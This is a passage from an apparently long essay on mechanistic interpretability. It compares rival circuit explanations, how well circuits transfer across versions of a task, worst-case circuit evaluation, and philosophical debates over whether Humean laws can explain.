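The two numbers cancel exactly when $i$ and $j$ are equal. If $i$ is 4 and $j$ is 2, they add up to 4 and the neuron is active. If $i$ is 2 and $j$ is 4, they add up to −4 and the neuron outputs 0, so the network needs a second neuron with the signs reversed. When either neuron is active, the card cannot have gone from position 5 to position 1, so the network can lower the score of every answer that sends it there. Doing this for all 25 combinations of starting and final positions leaves only the right answer.

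This account uses no matrices. It is named after cosets, and the 24 shuffles that move the card in position 5 to a given position form one.

### A third account of the same neurons

According to *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, both teams described single neurons correctly, but neither worked out how the neurons fit together.

The structure they missed is easiest to picture with four cards. If each card is a corner of a tetrahedron, a pyramid with four identical triangular faces, then every shuffle turns or reflects the tetrahedron so that its corners land on corners. A three-by-three matrix describes that movement. For five cards, the larger matrices rearrange five evenly spaced points in four dimensions in the same way. Each neuron is associated with a pair of these points, and the number it gets from a shuffle depends on how the shuffle moves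 one of them.

This explains both earlier findings. The number is a weighted sum of the entries in the shuffle's matrix, which is the pattern Chughtai and colleagues saw. Because there are only five points, it can take only five values, which is the pattern Stander and colleagues saw. The paper proves that a neuron's numbers for the shuffles have this form if and only if they show both patterns.

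It also shows what each account left out. The first did not explain how neurons that can only add numbers and cut off negative totals multiply matrices. The second did not explain why the network uses numbers like those in the table. Many other choices would cancel in the right places but nearly cancel in wrong ones. For example, if the first shuffle's numbers began −4 and −3.9 instead of −4 and −2, the total for $i = 2$ and $j = 1$ would be only 0.1, and the network could hardly distinguish this miss from a card that reached its target.

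To compare the accounts, the researchers turned them into compact proofs of accuracy for 100 trained networks. In the new account, a circuit has a neuron for each of the 25 ordered pairs of points, and a network that followed it perfectly would treat all 14,400 pairs of shuffles alike. The proof therefore only needs to check one pair and calculate how far the real network departs from the ideal one. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks, and took 0.75 seconds on average, about a third of the 2.20 seconds needed to run every input. Proofs based on cosets guaranteed 0% for every network, and the researchers could not get a useful guarantee from the matrix account either.

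The new account also explains why networks learn one set of matrices with four rows much more often than another set of the same size, which had been a puzzle in the earlier work. The common set moves 5 points around and needs 25 neurons, while the rare one moves at least 10 points and needs 100.

But the account covers only about half of the networks. For most of the others the guarantee was close to 0%, and many of those lacked the neurons for some pairs of points or combined them inconsistently. All of them still showed both of the earlier patterns. Compact proofs rely on worst-case assumptions, so a guarantee of 0% is only weak evidence against an explanation. A more serious problem for the coset account is that when the later researchers repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network it cannot describe, the results again seemed to support it.

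Neither of the two seemingly tied systems was the best in Lewis's terms. A third was stronger than both and kept most of what each had got right. The two teams' observations about single neurons had never conflicted. They disagreed about how the neurons work together, and both had claimed more about that than they had shown.

### Different circuits for the same computation

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can run the same search several times and see whether it finds the same circuit each time. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* did this for a copying task, in which a model reads a sequence such as A B C D, then some unrelated words, then A B C, and has to continue with D. The researchers extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, using rare words for some and common words for others.

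The circuits looked quite different. In the largest model, two circuits found with words of similar frequency shared on average 38.5% of the edges that appeared in either, compared with 36.6% for words of different frequency. The gap is small but statistically reliable, and someone who compared only the edges might conclude that the model copies rare words by a different mechanism.

Tests of what the circuits do gave no reliable support for that. The researchers added the edges that the search had selected for only one range of word frequencies to the core that all the circuits shared. These edges improved accuracy on words outside that range 81–97% as much as on words within it. In every model except the smallest, when the researchers replaced the activations for a rare word with those for a common one, or the reverse, the output followed the replacement at least 94% of the time. To check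 that such tests can detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to copy after one cue and to answer from memory after another. In those transformers, the circuits differed in what they did as well as in their edges.

These results also bear on Lewis's rule for ties. The edges that appeared under all five conditions (four ranges of frequency and a mixture) recovered only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy in the largest model, and 71% in the smallest. Including edges that appeared under at least three conditions recovered nearly all of the remaining accuracy in the four larger models, so majority agreement works much better, at least for this task. If any one of several edges will do, each search may keep a different one, and a rule that accepts only what every explanation has in common discards them all.

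The paper's title may still overstate the result. In the network with two copies of its input, the circuit with only $A$ and the circuit with only $B$ would be interchangeable in tests like these, although they contain different nodes. The experiments show that the circuits perform the same computation, but not whether they are partial views of one set of parts or separate routes that can replace each other. An engineer who wanted to remove the model's ability to copy would need to know which. The study also did not look for differences between positions in the text, or between features within a single component.

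### Testing whether two explanations are equivalent

Some explanations differ but predict the same result for every possible experiment. Méloux and colleagues mention Lagrange's and Hamilton's formulations of classical mechanics, which use different quantities but make the same predictions. Two explanations of a network might be equivalent in this way, or they might predict different results for an intervention that nobody has tried.

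Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, separate these cases by counting two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. They think it is a mistake to compare interpretations one at a time, because one circuit can have many interpretations and one interpretation can fit many circuits. Under their definition, whether "not $p$" and "q and not $p$" are equivalent depends on which interventions are allowed. If researchers may set $p$ and $q$ to 0 together, a network that then outputs 1 implements only "not $p$", so the two are rivals. Otherwise, they describe the same thing.

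Sun and Toneva also devised a test of whether two networks share an interpretation, which works even if nobody knows what the interpretation is. They make variants of each network by changing parts outside its circuit, which should leave the interpretation as it was. They then check whether a network's activations are more similar to those of its own variant or to those of the other network, where similarity means how well a linear function can convert one set of activations into the other. If both networks work the same way, the variant should be the closer of the two only about half the time. With $f$ as the fraction of comparisons in which it is closer, the score is

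$$1 - |2f - 1|,$$

which is 1 when $f$ is a half and 0 when the variant always wins.

They tried the test on a task with known answers, deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains every number from 1 to 10. They wrote six algorithms for it, four that sort the list and two that count, and built 100 transformers for each. Pairs of transformers with the same algorithm scored high. Pairs with different sorting algorithms scored 0.43 on average, and pairs with one sorting and one counting algorithm scored 0.01. The test can therefore detect partly similar algorithms as well as identical ones.

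On the indirect-object task, earlier studies had found one circuit in two sizes of GPT-2 and a different one across the Pythia models. The scores were consistent with those findings, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. Sun and Toneva could not explain some exceptions, such as a raised score between the 160-million-parameter Pythia model and GPT-2 Medium.

If the test indicates that a small Pythia model and one with 2.8 billion parameters share an interpretation, researchers can study the small one and apply what they learn to the other. But they have to know roughly where each network's circuit is before they can make the variants, and if the circuit they identify leaves out a backup route, they would change a part that matters. Similar activations are also only indirect evidence of a shared algorithm. Sun and Toneva prove limits on how much similarity in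 activations can differ from similarity in algorithms, but those limits are loose when an interpretation is so abstract that very different networks can implement it.

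## Do compact explanations hold on inputs they were not built from?

Researchers usually test an explanation on inputs much like the ones they used to find it, often sentences from a few templates. But the claim that GPT-2 small picks out the name that occurs only once also applies to sentences nobody has tried. Explanations that score equally well on one set of inputs can lead to different predictions on another, and all of those predictions can be wrong.

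### Laws, accidents and untried cases

Philosophers use cases that never happened to tell laws from accidental patterns. In a well-known example from 1947, Nelson Goodman noted that all the coins in his pocket on VE Day were silver. It doesn't follow that a copper penny would have been silver if he had put it there. But copper conducts electricity, so a wooden spoon would have conducted if it had been copper. Only the statement about copper supports a counterfactual, which is a claim about what would have happened if things had been different.

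The best-system account has to explain how laws can tell us what would have happened if they only summarise what actually happens. On Lewis's view, "if this zinc coin had been copper, it would have weighed 3 grams" is true if, among the possible worlds where the coin is copper, it weighs 3 grams in those most like its own. Sharing the same laws counts heavily towards making two worlds alike, so Lewis picks out the laws first and then uses them to settle counterfactuals. In the toy world of 1,000 coins, "all copper coins weigh 3 grams" is a law, so we hold it fixed when we imagine the zinc coin as copper. We can also imagine a copper coin among the five nearest the centre, because it is not a law that those five are zinc.

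Critics find this too easy, because holding a summary of actual events fixed doesn't seem to give us a reason to apply it to other events. A Humean can reply that a short statement that fits hundreds of varied cases is a better guide to a new case than one that fits five. This reply works only if the cases are numerous and varied, as they are for Lewis, who starts from the entire history of a world. A researcher may have only a few hundred similar sentences.

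Suppose every test sentence has the form "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the first name is the correct answer. The rule "output the first name" would then belong to the best system for those sentences, because it is always correct and is shorter than "output the name that occurs only once". But it works only because whoever wrote the test happened to put the correct name first. If the sentences began "When John and Mary" instead, the rule would be wrong every time.

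Experiments can partly settle whether a rule about a network supports counterfactuals, because anyone can give the network a new sentence. Goodman's example can't be tested this way, since nobody can go back and put a copper penny in his pocket.

### Simplified models that match only on familiar data

In an early experiment of this kind, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, 2023) trained small transformers on strings of nested brackets, such as ([]){}, with 20 types of bracket nested up to 10 deep. The networks had to choose the closing bracket that matched an opening one at least 10 positions back. They were nearly perfect on bracket patterns absent from training, and right about 75% of the time when the nesting was deeper than in training.

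Each network had two layers, each with one attention head. The first layer's head appears to compute each position's nesting depth, and the second layer's head uses that depth to find the most recent unmatched opening bracket. It does this by comparing a list of 32 numbers for the current position with a similar list for every earlier position. Friedman and colleagues simplified these lists by keeping only the few directions in which they varied most across 1,000 training strings.

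With four directions instead of 32, the simplified network made the same prediction as the original nearly 100% of the time on familiar bracket patterns. On unfamiliar patterns, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified network often disagreed with it. Grouping the lists into clusters and replacing each one with the centre of its cluster had a similar effect. Someone who trusted either simplification would have underestimated what the original network could do.

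The simplified lists kept coarse information about depth, such as whether it was odd or even, but lost some finer detail. The coarse information was enough for familiar patterns. Including unfamiliar patterns when choosing the directions might help, but Friedman and colleagues doubt that it would always be enough. Information that matters only in difficult cases may account for so little of the overall variation that the method still discards it.

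Another simplification, which did not depend on any data, made the second head attend only to its highest-scoring position instead of spreading its attention. This version matched the original on everything except deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate. That is still a failure of faithfulness, because the simplified version gets some inputs right that the original gets wrong.

The researchers also trained larger models to predict the next character in Java code, then tested them on JavaScript, PHP and Go. They simplified one attention head at a time and counted only characters that the original model predicted correctly. The simplified models agreed with the originals consistently more often on Java than on the other languages. The difference was small for spaces and keywords, and larger for closing brackets and for words that had already appeared in the code. Simplifying one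 head that seemed to copy earlier text reduced agreement on repeated words to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages.

These experiments used small models and simplified one component at a time. Researchers have since studied the same question for whole circuits in ordinary language models.

### Moving a circuit to another version of the task

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, wrote several versions of four tasks, changing the wording or difficulty but not the underlying problem. For the indirect-object task, they added a third person or an extra sentence, used the passive voice, reversed the order of the names, or replaced the names with labels such as "Person X". They searched for a circuit on each version separately, keeping 5% of the network's edges, and tested each circuit on the other versions.

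The table gives results for GPT-2 small. Each figure is the percentage of the network's logit difference that the circuit recovers, so it measures how faithful the circuit is to the network's outputs.

| Circuit found on | Two people | Three people | Extra sentence | Passive | Letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 73 | 42 | 61 | 55 | 56 |
| Three people | 68 | 56 | 72 | 68 | 61 |
| Extra sentence | 55 | 37 | 56 | 51 | 53 |
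| Passive | 71 | 36 | 37 | 52 | 58 |
| Letters | 60 | 67 | 56 | 59 | 83 |

The circuit found on two-person sentences recovers 73% of the difference on those sentences, but 42% on sentences with three people. The circuit found on three-person sentences recovers 56% there, so only 14 of the 31 points lost come from using the two-person circuit. GPT-2 small is also right on only 61% of three-person sentences, which may make any circuit for them harder to find.

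In three of the table's five columns, a circuit from another version does better than the version's own. The table leaves out a circuit found only on sentences that name the subject first. That circuit recovered at least 68% on all five versions and beat each version's own circuit except on letters. Narrow data therefore doesn't always produce an accidental explanation, and a circuit's score on its own data poorly predicts how well it will work on other data.

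Rai and colleagues compare each borrowed circuit with the one found on the version they are testing. They count a transfer as a failure only if the borrowed circuit falls short by more than they would expect from the random choice of test sentences, typically about 6 percentage points.

| | Pairs of versions | Transfer both ways | Transfer one way | Transfer neither way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four tasks, three models | 136 | 43 | 86 | 7 |
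| Indirect-object task | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |

A circuit can transfer in only one direction even if both versions of a task share a mechanism, because one search may have found parts that both versions need while the other missed some of them. Rai and colleagues treat only failure in both directions as evidence of different mechanisms. Three of the four such failures on the indirect-object task occurred between names and letters, one each in GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Even then, the circuits taken from the other version recovered 56–79% of the logit difference.

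How well circuits transfer also depends on the task. In one task, a model reads which box holds each of eight objects, then must name the contents of one box. In Qwen, a circuit found with questions about the third object recovered only 39% of the logit difference on questions about the eighth, while a circuit found with questions about the eighth recovered 93%. But in Llama, a circuit found on sums such as "10 + 50 =" worked just as well on sums written out in words.

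Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) are more pessimistic in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*. They found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts that required GPT-2 small to choose between singular and plural verbs. The prompt templates fell into two groups, and circuits from different groups shared almost no edges. Wu and colleagues argue that because people can word a task in countless ways, nobody may ever find a complete circuit for it, or be sure how editing a circuit will change the model's behaviour on a new wording. In one case, they tried to use a circuit from one sentence to make the model favour plural verbs in another, but it favoured singular ones.

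They also tested whether sparsity had led the sparse models that Gao and colleagues trained to use one circuit for every wording, and found that it hadn't. Circuits for different wordings overlapped more in sparser models, but so did circuits for different tasks, perhaps because these models had fewer parts and reused them.

A small overlap in edges is weaker evidence of separate mechanisms than a failed transfer, because the copying circuits in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* did the same job even though many of their edges differed. Wu and colleagues' results show that the edges a search selects depend heavily on wording, but Rai and colleagues' results suggest that the underlying mechanism depends on it less often.

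### Do larger circuits transfer better?

Circuits must eventually hold on new inputs as edges are added, because a circuit that contains every edge is the whole network. For small circuits, Rai and colleagues found no uniform pattern on the indirect-object task. On some versions of the task, a circuit scored well below its score on the version it was built from, while on others it matched or beat that score.

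A larger circuit may transfer better because it includes parts needed for tasks it was never meant to explain. A circuit for addition recovered almost nothing on the unrelated box task while it contained less than 10% of the network's edges, and a circuit for the box task failed at addition until it contained about 20%. Improving transfer this way makes the explanation less compact and doesn't show that the original was more general than it seemed.

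Using more varied prompts has a similar drawback. When Rai and colleagues searched for a circuit in Llama using an equal mixture of addition and box questions, they found one with 5% of the edges that recovered 92% of the logit difference on addition and 70% on boxes. Circuits found on either task alone recovered at most 12% on the other. In mixtures like this one, 88–99% of the combined circuit's edges also appeared in at least one of the single-task circuits. The search had apparently joined two separate explanations, which can cover both tasks without supporting any conclusion about a third.

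### What an average can hide

An average faithfulness score depends on how common each kind of input is. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 inputs are of a rare kind. Rule A is wrong only on those 100, while rule B makes 100 errors spread evenly across all the inputs.

| | All inputs | Rare inputs | All inputs, if 30% were rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A | 99% right | 0% right | 70% right |
| Rule B | 99% right | 99% right | 99% right |

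The rules have the same average, but only rule B would keep that average if the mixture of inputs changed. A random test may not include the rare kind of input at all. If 1 input in 10,000 is of that kind, a test of 1,000 inputs will miss it about 90% of the time, and researchers would need about 30,000 inputs for a 95% chance of including at least one.

*Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) tests how badly three published circuits do in the worst case. It runs each circuit on 1,000 inputs and replaces the activations outside the circuit with those from each of 1,000 other inputs in turn, which gives a million combinations per circuit. For each combination, it measures the KL divergence between the network's next-token probabilities and the circuit's, which is 0 if the two match exactly and has no upper limit.

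| Circuit | Average | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

If the network were certain of the next word, and the divergence used natural logarithms, a value of 5.15 would mean that the circuit gave that word a probability of about 0.6%, and a value of 14.64 would mean about 1 in 2.3 million. So the indirect-object circuit did badly even on average, partly because this test is harsher than the original. It compares probabilities for every possible token instead of two names, and the replacement activations can come from a sentence about a different object and place.

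The worst cases for this circuit often involved a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that parts of the network outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. The test sentences mentioned only eight objects, so the test may have missed other failures.

The greater-than circuit completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Even in the circuit's ten worst cases, its most likely answer matched the network's. These cases were the worst because they combined a starting year late in the century, which leaves few possible answers, with replacement activations from a sentence whose year ended in 01, which allows almost any answer.

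An extreme score doesn't always mean that a circuit has failed. Wu and colleagues divide the circuit's effect by the network's and measure how far the result is from 1. If a change to the prompt shifts the network's preference by 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.21, the ratio is 21 and the error score is 20, although the two shifts differ by only 0.2. In their experiments, most of the extreme scores came from prompts where the network's effect was close to zero. Small denominators don't explain the kisses and necklaces, because KL divergence doesn't divide by the network's effect.

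With larger samples, researchers can estimate an upper limit on how common large errors are. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate that about 1,050 independent samples are enough to find, with 95% confidence, an error level that at least 99% of inputs stay below. Raising both percentages to 99.9% takes about 31,000 samples. But these guarantees apply only to the kinds of input sampled. Worst-case proofs can cover every input, though so far only for tiny networks.

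### Known limits

A defender of compact explanations can reply that laws have limits too. Hooke's law gives the force needed to stretch a spring as

$$F = kx,$$

where $x$ is the distance stretched and $k$ is the spring's stiffness. It fails if someone stretches the spring too far, and engineers go on using it. Likewise, a circuit that fails on "Person X" and "Person Y" may still explain what the network does with names.

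The reply works for Hooke's law because an engineer can look up the limit for a type of steel and know in advance whether the law will apply. A circuit also needs limits that someone can check before comparing it with the network. Saying that a circuit works on the sentences that the network processes with that circuit is circular, because it gives no way to identify those sentences in advance.

Wu and colleagues propose defining a task as the set of prompts that engage the same circuit. This may be a good way to find where one mechanism ends and another begins. But stating a circuit's limits also requires describing those prompts without referring to the circuit, and they acknowledge that nobody has a principled way to tell which prompt templates share a circuit.

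Rai and colleagues have made some progress with a method that identifies which edges matter for each prompt, groups prompts that rely on similar edges, and finds a circuit for each group. In GPT-2 small, it exactly separated prompts with names from prompts with letters, without using labels. Anyone can tell whether a new sentence uses names or letters, so this boundary can be used to limit where each circuit is claimed to apply. Other groups were less clear. Passive sentences, for example, were split across three groups. Rai and colleagues leave open how to assign new prompts to groups and what to do with groups that nobody can describe.

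An explanation with limits should therefore state which inputs it covers, how researchers tested it, and how it scored, both on average and on each kind of input, including kinds that played no part in finding it. For the circuit in the first row of the earlier table, that might read: "On sentences about two named people, this circuit recovers 73% of GPT-2 small's logit difference. With a third person, an extra sentence, the passive voice or letters for names, it recovers 42–61%." This description is short and true, but it supports no conclusion about untested wordings.

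If every new wording needs its own entry, the explanation will resemble one of Schrenk's index laws with too many exceptions. A good statement of limits would be short and would also apply to new wordings. The reason for the greater-than circuit's worst cases, for example, also applies to years outside the test. A team could check this by writing sentences of a new kind and predicting where its circuit will fail before running it on them.

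## Can a summary of behaviour explain that behaviour?

A rule that correctly predicts what a network will do on new sentences may not explain why the network does it. Suppose someone asks why GPT-2 small continued a sentence with "Mary", and is told that it nearly always outputs the name that occurs only once. This answer seems to describe how the network behaves in other cases like this one, without giving a reason for any of them. Philosophers have made the same complaint about the best-system account, according to which the laws of nature are the best summary of everything that happens.

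### Laws that govern and laws that summarise

Loewer (2019), in *Humean Laws and Explanation*, recalls that Descartes and Newton thought of laws as principles describing how God moves matter. Such laws were supposed to govern events and to form one simple system covering all of them. Most philosophers have since dropped God from the theory, and they disagree about whether to keep the idea that laws govern events or the idea that they form a simple system.

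David Armstrong thought that laws govern what happens. He took a law to be a relation between properties in which one necessitates the other, as being copper necessitates conducting electricity. Tim Maudlin takes laws to be basic ingredients of the world that produce later states from earlier ones. Lewis and other Humeans think that laws only describe what happens.

In *The Non-Governing Conception of Laws of Nature*, Beebee (2000) compares Humean laws to generalisations that God writes at the front of a Big Book of Facts to help people learn its contents. These generalisations shorten the book but don't make anything happen.

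### The circularity objection

Armstrong argued in 1983 that laws of this kind cannot explain anything. "All Fs are Gs" amounts to "all observed Fs are Gs and all unobserved Fs are Gs", so anyone who uses it to explain why the observed Fs are Gs is partly using a fact to explain itself. In 2007 Maudlin made a similar charge against Humeans in general. He argued that if events make the laws what they are, people cannot use those laws to explain the events.

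Duguid (2021), in *Lawful Humean explanations are not circular*, sets out the objection in steps that Michael Hicks and Peter van Elswyk formulated in 2015. Applied to the yellow flame of burning sodium salts, an example that Marc Lange uses, they run as follows:

1. Laws are generalisations, such as "all sodium salts burn with a yellow flame".
2. The instances of a generalisation help to explain why it is true, so this flame's being yellow helps to explain the law.
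3. Laws explain their instances, so the law explains why this flame is yellow.
4. If A helps to explain B, and B helps to explain C, then A helps to explain C.
5. Therefore, this flame's being yellow helps to explain itself.

Duguid notes that, by the same reasoning, the way particles behave a century from now would help to explain how they behave today, because future instances also help to make the law true.

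Loewer (1996), in *Humean Supervenience*, replied that Armstrong's argument would rule out too many explanations. On a standard view, a law explains a fact by logically implying it, which it can do only if the fact is already part of what the law states.

Loewer's better-known reply, in *Two Accounts of Laws and Time*, distinguishes a metaphysical explanation, which says what a fact consists in, from a scientific one, which typically cites earlier events and laws. For example, we explain scientifically why a balloon burst by saying that someone heated the air inside it, and we explain the air's temperature metaphysically by saying that it consists in the average energy of the molecules. On this view, the yellow flame is part of what the law consists in, and the law helps to explain the flame scientifically. Loewer sees no circle here because the two explanations are of different kinds.

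Lange (2012), in *Grounding, scientific explanation, and Humean laws*, answered that the two kinds of explanation are connected. If E helps to explain F scientifically, and E holds because of D, then D also helps to explain F scientifically. For example, an object may tip over because its centre of mass is not above its base. The centre of mass is where it is because of the positions and masses of the object's parts, so those also help to explain why the object tips over. If this principle replaces step 4, the circularity returns. The flame helps to make the law what it is, and the law explains the flame scientifically, so the flame helps to explain itself scientifically.

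### Breaking the chain

Humeans have given several reasons for rejecting Lange's principle. Loewer thinks the principle holds for causes, because whatever makes up a cause helps produce the effect. But Humean laws don't cause anything, so he sees no reason to extend it to them.

In *Humean Laws, Explanatory Circularity, and the Aim of Scientific Explanation*, Dorst argues that Humeans should expect no systematic link between scientific and metaphysical explanation. On his view, scientists have reason to value explanations because they lead to theories that are useful for prediction, while metaphysical explanations have a different aim.

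Hicks (2020), in *Breaking the explanatory circle*, denies that laws directly explain events. For example, a beer is bitter because it contains a lot of hops. The law that heavily hopped beers are bitter explains why the hops account for the bitterness. The law works like a rule of inference, which connects a premise to a conclusion without being a premise itself.

Hicks also points out that explanations contain hidden contrasts, and that they can be chained together only if those contrasts match. Someone may be tipsy because they drank a Pabst, and they may have drunk it because they prefer Pabst to Heineken. But they are not tipsy because they prefer Pabst, since a Heineken would have had the same effect. Having a Pabst rather than nothing explains why they are tipsy, whereas their preference explains why they had a Pabst rather than a Heineken. Similarly, a yellow flame helps to explain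 why the generalisation about sodium is true rather than false, but the generalisation can explain things only because it is a law rather than an accident.

*A new circularity in explanations by Humean laws of nature* (Lange, 2023) offers an argument designed to avoid these objections. On Lewis's account, each yellow flame adds to the number of facts that the generalisation covers, which helps it qualify as a law rather than an accident. Being a law gives the generalisation its power to explain. So each flame helps give the law its power to explain that same flame. Both steps are about what something consists in, so the argument doesn't mix two kinds of explanation, and the contrasts match.

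A Humean can accept this conclusion and deny that it is a problem by arguing that a scientific explanation need not cite anything the event depends on. Duguid holds that "Humean laws are not responsible for anything". Lange replies that citing a law doesn't explain an event if the law isn't responsible for it. The dispute is about whether an explanation must identify something the event depends on or need only show that the event fits a pattern.

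### Explanation as unification

Philosophers who think that fitting a pattern is enough for explanation often appeal to unification. Philip Kitcher developed this view from remarks by Carl Hempel. It holds that an explanation reduces the number of facts we have to accept as basic. In the toy world where every coin fits the two generalisations about weight, someone who accepts those generalisations and knows each coin's metal doesn't have to accept any coin's weight as a separate fact. On this view, a good summary is therefore an explanation, but an accidental generalisation about the five coins nearest the centre explains almost nothing, because it covers so few facts.

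The view also gives Humeans a reason to reject Lange's original principle. A law unifies the flames, and replacing it with a list of thousands of separate flames would lose that unification. So the law can explain a flame even though the individual flames that make it true cannot.

Duguid argues that people give explanations of this kind all the time. For example, they say that a raven is black because all ravens are black, or that a student sits at the back of the lecture theatre because all the cool kids do. Lange doubts that these generalisations do the explaining. The student may sit there for the same reason as the others, or may be an outsider who wants to look cool. Lange adds that the famous unifications in science did more than find a pattern. Newton found a single force behind both falling bodies and the orbits of the planets, and the theory that gases consist of moving molecules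 explained why their pressure rises when they are compressed.

Even so, a pattern can help by narrowing down the possible reasons, though it doesn't identify the actual one. If all the cool kids sit at the back, this student probably isn't there just because they arrived late.

### Two readings of one rule about GPT-2 small

"The model copies the name that appeared once" can be read as a summary of outputs alone, in this case the network's preferences across Wang and colleagues' test sentences. It unifies them well, since one line replaces a list of 100,000 preferences and gets very few wrong. It also predicts the network's preference in similar sentences. But if someone uses it to explain why the network preferred "Mary" in one of the test sentences, Armstrong's complaint applies, because that preference is one of those the rule summarises.

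Even the word "copies" is too strong on this reading. One network might count how often each name occurs and choose the name that occurs once, while another might detect the repeated name and lower its score. Both could give the same outputs on all 100,000 sentences, so we cannot tell from the outputs which method a network uses.

The same summary explains more when located components support it. In the circuit that Wang and colleagues proposed, earlier heads signal that "John" has already appeared, and that signal leads the name mover heads to copy "Mary". If this account is right, the answer depends on signals from earlier in the same run. The explanation isn't circular, because each layer receives results only from the layers before it, so those signals don't depend on the answer.

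The claim that these heads generally behave this way is still a summary of many runs. The signal about "John" explains the answer in a particular run. The general claim explains why a signal of that kind leads to that kind of answer, which is the role Hicks gives to laws.

### What produces the pattern in a network

Philosophers who think that laws of nature govern events have trouble explaining how. Loewer objects that a law is not an event and so cannot cause anything, and that calling it a basic ingredient of the world doesn't explain how it makes events conform to it. In a network, by contrast, we know what produces the outputs, because a program calculates them from the weights and the input, layer by layer.

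This resembles Maudlin's description of physics. In *A Modest Proposal Concerning Laws, Counterfactuals, and Explanations*, he argues that the most basic laws describe how a system's state changes over time. Newton's second law does this, but only once a physicist adds the laws for particular forces. Similarly, a transformer's design fixes the general form of the calculation, and the weights fill in the details. Maudlin contrasts basic laws with looser generalisations, such as that certain plants grow towards the light. These hold only because of the underlying physics, and they have exceptions, such as when a nuclear explosion occurs near the plant. Likewise, the rule about names holds only as far as the weights make it hold.

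The circularity objection doesn't apply to an explanation that cites the weights. They were fixed before anyone ran the test sentences, so the answer "Mary" doesn't help to make them what they are. Lange's principle raises no problem here either. The weights exist as electrical states in a computer's memory, so the principle correctly implies that those states help to explain the output.

The weights also explain why GPT-2 small treats thousands of sentences alike, since the same weights produced all the answers. Consistent behaviour is much harder to explain in the universe as a whole. John Foster argued that if nothing made bodies obey the law of gravity, their consistent behaviour would be an astonishing coincidence. Loewer replies that coincidences are the results of chance, and that the most basic regularities are not. We can understand GPT-2 small's consistency without settling this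 dispute.

None of this refutes the Humean view of laws, which holds that the laws of physics the computer obeys are only summaries of what happens. But Humeans accept that one event in a computer can cause another, and Lewis gave an account of causation that does not require laws to govern events. The dispute over whether laws govern events therefore concerns the physics of the computer, and researchers can explain how the network produces its answers without resolving it.

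### Why the weights are not enough

An example Duguid discusses suggests that a complete record of a network's calculation is not the best explanation of its behaviour, even if the weights produce that behaviour. Records showed that more boys than girls were born in London in each of 82 years. In principle, someone could list the state of every particle in the city throughout that time, work out which arrangements were births, and count them. The list would show what the pattern consists in, but it would explain the Great Fire of London equally well, and the pattern would still look like a coincidence.

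The biologist Ronald Fisher gave a more useful explanation. Boys are more likely than girls to die before puberty, and natural selection favours having more children of whichever sex would otherwise be scarcer among adults. This explains why more boys than girls were born year after year, and why similar patterns should appear elsewhere.

Like the list of particles, a record of all the arithmetic in GPT-2 small shows exactly how the network reached "Mary" in one run, but not what that run has in common with thousands of others. An accurate account of the attention heads can show both, because it describes steps that produce the answer in each run and is short enough to make clear what many runs share.

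The difference matters most in cases that the output rule doesn't cover. The rule gives no answer when both names occur twice, because neither occurs only once. Wang and colleagues used their account of the heads to predict, correctly, that an extra "Mary" would make the network less accurate. The output rule also doesn't predict the effect of ablating the name movers, because it doesn't mention them.

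Researchers could add to the summary the results of experiments that intervene on the network's internal components. With enough of these results, the summary would begin to describe how the network produces its answers, so a summary can also be an explanation. A summary of outputs alone lets people predict familiar cases and see what those cases have in common, which may be all a user needs. But an engineer who wants to change the behaviour also has to know which parts of the network to edit, and patterns in its outputs can't identify them.

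## When does an inexact rule deserve to be called the network's mechanism?

An explanation can identify which parts of a network to edit and still be inexact. Wang and colleagues' circuit for choosing between "Mary" and "John" assigns a role to each of 26 attention heads, but its average logit difference is 13% away from the network's. On a strict view, the circuit only resembles the network's mechanism. But some philosophers think a good explanation should leave things out, and on their view some of the missing 13% may not matter.

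### Matching the parts

Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, say that a mechanistic explanation identifies the parts of a system, how they affect one another, and how they are organised to produce the behaviour. A statement about what goes on inside the system can be true without explaining the behaviour. For example, a language model multiplies matrices whether it gets a sum right or wrong, so this fact can't explain why it got one right. Millière and Buckner call treating such statements as explanations the "re-description fallacy".

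The philosopher Carl Craver distinguishes models that show how a system could produce a behaviour from models that show how it actually does. Suppose one calculator works out 6 × 7 by adding 7 six times, while another looks up the answer in a table. "It adds 7 six times" correctly predicts what both calculators will display, but describes how only the first one works.

In 2011, Craver and David Kaplan proposed a requirement that separates these cases. The variables in an explanatory model must correspond to parts, activities or other features of the mechanism, and the dependencies between the variables must correspond to causal relations in it. In the calculator that adds, one part holds the running total. If an engineer increases that total by 1 halfway through, the calculator will display 43. The other calculator has no running total to change, so the model fails the requirement for that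 calculator.

The best argument for this view is that it explains why some accurate models are useless for repairs. Even perfect accuracy doesn't supply the information a repair needs. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) makes a similar argument about networks that scientists train to predict natural phenomena. Such a network might predict every outcome correctly without working the way the phenomenon does. The same could be true of a rule that predicts every output of a network.

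### Near misses

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives a similar definition for networks. A network implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. Researchers may first redescribe the network's activations in terms of other variables, such as directions instead of neurons. The algorithm and the network must match exactly under corresponding interventions.

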